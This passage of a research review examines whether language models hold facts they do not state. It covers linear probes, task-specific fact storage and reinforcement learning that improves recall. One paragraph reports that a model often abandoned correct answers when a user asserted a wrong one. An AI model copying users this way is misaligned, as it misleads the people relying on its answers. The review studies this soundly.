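| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Two correct and four wrong answers make eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. "Volvo" is more likely to be written than three of the wrong answers, and "Volvo Buses" is less likely than all four, so K is 3/8. The internal score ranks the correct answer higher in all eight pairs. But it gives even the best answer less than 0.5, so it would have rejected all six answers as a yes/no test, and only their ranking is informative.

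### The probe and its results

The internal score comes from a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's hidden states. It multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability that the answer is correct. Gekhman and colleagues trained it on 2,000 questions, each with one correct and one wrong answer, and chose the layer that worked best on a separate set of about 200 questions.

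They applied the scores to 1,000 direct answers per question from each of three models, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. The roughly 1,700 questions covered spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. Another model labeled each distinct answer as correct or wrong. They added the reference answer for the 64% of questions where it hadn't appeared.

The internal score outperformed every external score for all three models and all four relations. On average, K was 40% higher in relative terms with the internal score than with the best external one. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama.

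For 9% of the questions, the probe's top-ranked answer was correct, but the model never produced it. The share falls to 7.2% when counting only cases where the model also gave the reference answer a probability below 1%. Luck can't explain this, because the paper's counts imply over 200 different candidates for each question about spouses, and a random order would put the true name first about 0.5% of the time.

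### Did the probe learn the task itself?

A trained probe can succeed without revealing anything the model knows, just as a trained prompt got answers from a network with random weights. Gekhman and colleagues took several precautions against this:

- They removed every training question that also appeared in the test. For relations such as marriage, they also made sure that the same couple couldn't appear in both sets with the names reversed.
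- They used wrong answers that the model itself had produced. Invented wrong answers would often be improbable, and the probe might then learn to detect improbable text.
- They trained only on questions that the model answered correctly. Otherwise the probe might learn to recognize questions the model can answer, without being able to tell one answer from another.
- They compared answers only within a question, so a probe that merely detects easy questions gains nothing.

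The 9% result also rules out the simple explanation that the probe only tracked the model's own output probabilities. If it had, an answer the model never produced would have ranked near the bottom.

The form of the answers is harder to rule out as an explanation. The correct training answers all matched the reference wording exactly, while the wrong ones were sampled at a temperature of 2, which produces stranger text. The probe may have learned to prefer names written as the database writes them, which is how the added reference answers are written. Most wrong answers sampled at a temperature of 1 are probably ordinary names too, so this preference is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Adding wrong names from the same database would test this explanation. The Volvo example has a similar weakness, because a rule that prefers answers sharing a word with the question would also get all eight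 pairs right.

Gekhman and colleagues report no control with shuffled labels or with another model's hidden states. The probe was also trained on 2,000 labeled examples, while the external scores used none. Their definition requires the internal score to beat every possible external score, and a trained combination of the three external scores might have narrowed the gap.

Later experiments suggest how much such controls can matter. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a small Qwen3 model whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered "yes" every time. A probe ranked a valid conclusion above an invalid one 96% of the time, and the difference between the model's own scores for "yes" and "no" did so 89% of the time. Much of the apparent hidden knowledge was therefore already present in the output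 scores. The model favored "yes" too strongly, and requiring a larger difference before counting an answer as "yes" raised its accuracy from 50% to 81%. In a version with 8 billion weights, the probe's advantage over the output scores nearly vanished.

A bias toward "yes" can't explain the *Inside-Out* gap, because K depends only on the order of the answers, and adding the same amount to every score doesn't change that order. One of the three external scores was the model's own judgment of each answer, and the probe beat it even though it was the best of the three in every test. Villuri and colleagues also found something more relevant to the gap, that when models wrote free answers, ten features of the visible text predicted correctness at least as well as probes did. Gekhman and colleagues didn't test a baseline built on text features, though comparing answers within one question removes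 some of the cues it could use.

Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026) used other models as a control in *Masked by Consensus*. Their probes used only the hidden states for a question to predict whether the model would answer it correctly. Probes on a different model's hidden states did about as well overall, partly because two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions. On questions where only one of the two models was right, probes on a model's own hidden states had an advantage of about 5% for facts and none for mathematics. So hidden states seem to contain some information about what a particular model can recall, but much less than a probe's raw accuracy suggests.

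*Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) removes cues such as answer length by adding "True" or "False" after each answer and training the probe to predict whether that word is right. A correct answer followed by "False" and a wrong one followed by "True" belong to the same class, so a feature of the answer alone doesn't help the probe predict the class.

### Recognizing an answer and producing it

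Even a perfect probe would show only that the model can help pick out a supplied answer. To produce the answer, the model has to find it among all the names it could write. The supplied name can prompt the model to recall facts that the question doesn't, just as multiple-choice options may help a model get around the reversal curse. The model can also rank the correct answer first by elimination, if it has information against every other candidate.

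Gekhman and colleagues measured the practical difference by having the probe choose among the sampled answers. Greedy decoding was right on 21.2% of the questions, the answer with the highest total probability was right on 22.3%, and the probe's choice was right on 23.7%. Adding the reference answer to the candidates raised the probe's accuracy to 32.0%, but a user who doesn't know the answer can't add it.

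The experiments also used only one direct wording per question and no reasoning, so "hidden" means only that this prompt did not elicit the fact. The models might well state some of these facts if they could reason first.

Whether a model accepts a supplied answer is weaker evidence of what it knows than a ranking of candidate answers. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, collected 81 questions that Qwen2.5-7B got wrong twice. Asking again up to the fifth turn fixed two, and starting a new chat fixed none. When the user stated the correct answer, the model adopted it in 75–95% of cases. But it also often gave up a correct answer when the user stated a plausible wrong one, so it may have been copying the user in both cases. *Inside-Out* avoids this problem because it treats all candidate answers the same way, whether right or wrong.

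### Are these signals beliefs?

Herrmann and Levinstein set four requirements for beliefs: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. The *Inside-Out* probe does well on accuracy, but the other three remain open. Coherence would require the same ranking when a question is reworded, but each question had only one wording. Uniformity would require the probe to work on new subjects, but it was tested on the same four relations it was trained on. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025) found in *Language Models Know More Than They Show* that such probes generalize only to tasks that need similar skills. There is no evidence that the model uses what the probe detects, because nobody altered the hidden states to see whether the answers changed.

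A probe may also detect something other than truth. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) found that when a model gives a false answer because of a real association, its hidden states look much like those behind a true answer. Answering "BMW" to a question about the Volvo B58 is an error of this kind. Hidden states may therefore show that the model is recalling something without showing whether what it recalls fits the question.

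Tran compared four measures of a model's confidence in the same conversations: its stated confidence, the probability of its answer, its judgment of whether the answer was true, and a probe's score. These often moved in different directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's score rose both when the model kept a wrong answer and when it switched to the right one, so the score tracked the model's final answer. This result didn't hold on new questions for four other models.

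Probes may be less necessary for stronger models. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports that the probabilities models state are fairly good measures of their beliefs, especially for the most capable models. Its tests covered medical screening, a game of deception and forecasts of experiments. Gekhman and colleagues had found stated probabilities nearly useless for obscure facts, but their models had only 7 to 9 billion weights.

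### One store of facts or several

So far the question has been whether a fact is in the weights, which assumes that the model has one record of each fact and uses it to answer every kind of question. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, tested this assumption by tracking how the open model OLMo 3 acquired 230 facts during training. They asked the model about each fact in six formats, including open questions, fill-in-the-blank sentences, multiple choice and true/false statements.

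If a model kept a single record of each fact, a fact it can state in one format should be available in every other format it has learned to handle. In 47.9% of the 1,031 testable cases, the fact wasn't available by the expected point. For a larger version of the model, the figure was 50.3%.

Those percentages probably overstate the separation. Elhelo and colleagues counted a format as learned once the model got a quarter of the facts right in it, so many failures may have occurred while the model was still learning the format. But in the fully trained 7B model, the combination of fact and format explained 23% of the variation in scores. If the model had a single record of each fact and some formats were simply harder than others, these combinations would explain none of the variation.

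Facts that the model could produce in answer to an open question or by filling in a blank carried over to most other formats in 40–90% of cases, compared with 3–42% for facts it could only pick from given options or judge as true or false. Recognizing an answer is therefore a poor guide to whether the model can produce it, so the *Inside-Out* rankings are limited evidence about recall.

Elhelo and colleagues then looked for the parts of the network behind each combination. They worked with four finished models from the OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 families:

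1. For one fact in one format, they trained a mask that switches off a small set of the network's components.
2. The training rewarded masks that destroyed the answer in that format but left the same fact in other formats, and other facts in the same format, intact.
3. They tested each mask on new wordings.

For official languages in one OLMo 2 model, switching off the selected components cut accuracy on the target by 29–89%, depending on the format. Accuracy on everything else changed by at most 8%. When the researchers removed the country's name from the prompt, copying in the components' activity from the original prompt restored most answers.

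Elhelo and colleagues conclude that models store facts separately for different tasks. The results would also fit a single shared record that each task reaches by its own route, since cutting one route would leave the others working. Either way, a model can have access to a fact when answering one kind of question but not another. This complicates the label "recall failure" in the WikiProfile results. A model that completes a Wikipedia passage correctly but fails a question about it may lack a working route from that question to the fact.

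Reasoning seems to help by letting the model reach an answer in several ways. When Gemma 2 9B was asked which country a landmark is in, switching off the components for the format being tested cut direct accuracy by 20–72%, but accuracy with step-by-step reasoning by only 12–30%. Switching off the components for a different format cut direct accuracy by at most 8% and accuracy with reasoning by 11–31%. A model that writes out what it remembers about a landmark may state the country in another form and then copy it into its answer.

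These last figures use whichever other format did the most damage, and picking the worst case exaggerates the effect if reasoned answers vary more. The experiments also covered only well-known facts that the models could already state in every format. Reasoning mostly recovers facts that a direct question fails to bring out, so those facts may behave differently.

### Rewarding correct answers

Another way to look for unstated facts is to change the weights. Yang and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The model answers each question five times, directly and without reasoning. A correct answer earns 1 and any other response 0. The size of each adjustment depends on

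advantage = (reward − average reward of the five) / standard deviation of the five rewards

If one answer in five is correct, its advantage is 2 and that of each wrong answer is −0.5. If four are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 0.5. A correct answer therefore has a larger effect on training when it is rare, and five answers that are all right or all wrong provide no training signal.

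Such training could teach the model the facts in the test. To prevent this, Yang and colleagues compared every test question with its ten most similar training questions. They used a second model to check whether any of the ten asked for the same fact, and dropped the test question if one did. This removed 310 of 3,610 test questions from Natural Questions and 511 of 11,313 from TriviaQA. The table shows accuracy on the remaining questions before and after training.

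| Model | TriviaQA (%) | Natural Questions (%) | PopQA (%) | SimpleQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5 → 69.9 | 30.15 → 46.39 | 23.5 → 31.4 | 5.4 → 4.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 54.9 → 65.9 | 22.8 → 36.9 | 21.1 → 27.5 | 3.6 → 4.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 49.4 → 59.9 | 21.4 → 34.1 | 17.0 → 22.3 | 4.2 → 3.9 |

A Qwen2.5 model with 72 billion weights improved about as much on Natural Questions, from 34.6% to 49.6%. A majority vote over 32 answers from the untrained models gained very little. Step-by-step prompting gained more, but not consistently, and always less than training.

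Results on SimpleQA did not improve. Yang and colleagues suggest that the models were right too rarely to earn rewards. That can't be the whole reason, because training on the other question sets, where rewards were common, didn't help much with SimpleQA either. The models probably lack most of the facts needed to answer its questions. Ma and Hewitt, who rewarded correct answers after reasoning, also saw almost no change on SimpleQA.

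### Which wrong answers the training corrected

To see where the improvement came from, Yang and colleagues took the questions each model got wrong under greedy decoding before retraining, and counted how many of 128 random samples from that same model were correct. On Natural Questions, retraining corrected about 52% of the questions with 9 to 16 correct samples and about 84% of those with at least 65. It also corrected 6–13% of the questions with no correct samples.

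The last group does not prove that the model holds deeply buried facts, because 128 samples can easily miss an answer with a probability of 1%. Some corrections may also just be better guesses. And if the grader regularly rejects the model's usual wording of a correct answer, the count will be zero even though the model kept giving that answer.

Questions with no correct samples were also the most useful to train on. They made up about 18% of the training data, but training on them alone produced about 83% of the full improvement. The same number of questions with 3 to 64 correct samples produced 70%, and the same number with more than 64 produced 31%. These shares add up to far more than 100%, so the models must have learned largely the same thing from each group. Since the test asked for different facts, what they learned must be something general, such as a better way of retrieving names,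 a more suitable form of answer or a greater tendency to guess.

### Recall or the form of the answer

Because the grader makes errors, some of the improvement it measured may come from the form of the answers. When people checked 100 answers from before the training and 100 from after it, they accepted 56 and 64. The grader accepted 45 and 59. The improvement was therefore 14 points by the grader's judgments and 8 by people's, and with samples this small, the 8-point improvement has a margin of error of about 14 points.

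Other results suggest that form isn't the main cause. Ordinary fine-tuning on the reference answers also teaches a model what a good answer looks like, yet it changed accuracy on Natural Questions by only −0.7 to +2.6 points. Rewarding only exact matches with the reference wording should teach form even more directly, and it raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.7 points. Both comparisons are imperfect, because fine-tuning on facts a model doesn't know may encourage it to make things up, and rewards for exact matches are so rare that the model has little chance to learn.

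Guessing may also have contributed, because this training, like Ma and Hewitt's, never penalized a wrong answer more than an abstention. Better recall probably accounts for a good part of the improvement on Natural Questions, but the published figures don't show how much.

### Why the gap narrows after training but not with reasoning

After training, a model's first one or two answers were as likely to include the right one as 16 or 32 answers had been before. The untrained models nearly caught up at 256 answers, so Yang and colleagues conclude that training mainly turns correct answers the model rarely gave into its most likely ones. The advantage of reasoning over direct answers, by contrast, remained at 100 samples and often grew as more were drawn.

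After retraining, the model still has to produce the name straight from the question, and mostly ranks the same possible answers in a better order. Reasoning doesn't change the weights but gives the model new text to draw on. After the model lists nine kings, a name that was extremely unlikely given the question alone can become the most likely one.

The test designs also differ in ways that could produce the same contrast. Natural Questions and TriviaQA include many answers that a model can guess by luck in 256 attempts, such as years and countries, which raises the untrained model's curve. Half of the questions in the reasoning experiment asked for answers that are much harder to guess, such as spouses and authors. Training may also make a model's answers less varied. In that case the curves would approach each other partly because the trained model found few new answers in further samples.

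Yang and colleagues compared training with step-by-step prompting only on single answers, so no one has plotted pass@k for all the methods on the same model and questions. The closest to a shared benchmark is SimpleQA, where training on direct answers did not improve models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, while reasoning nearly doubled pass@k for Qwen3-32B on the verified version. The larger model has probably stored more of these facts, so the difference may be due as much to what each model had stored as to the method.
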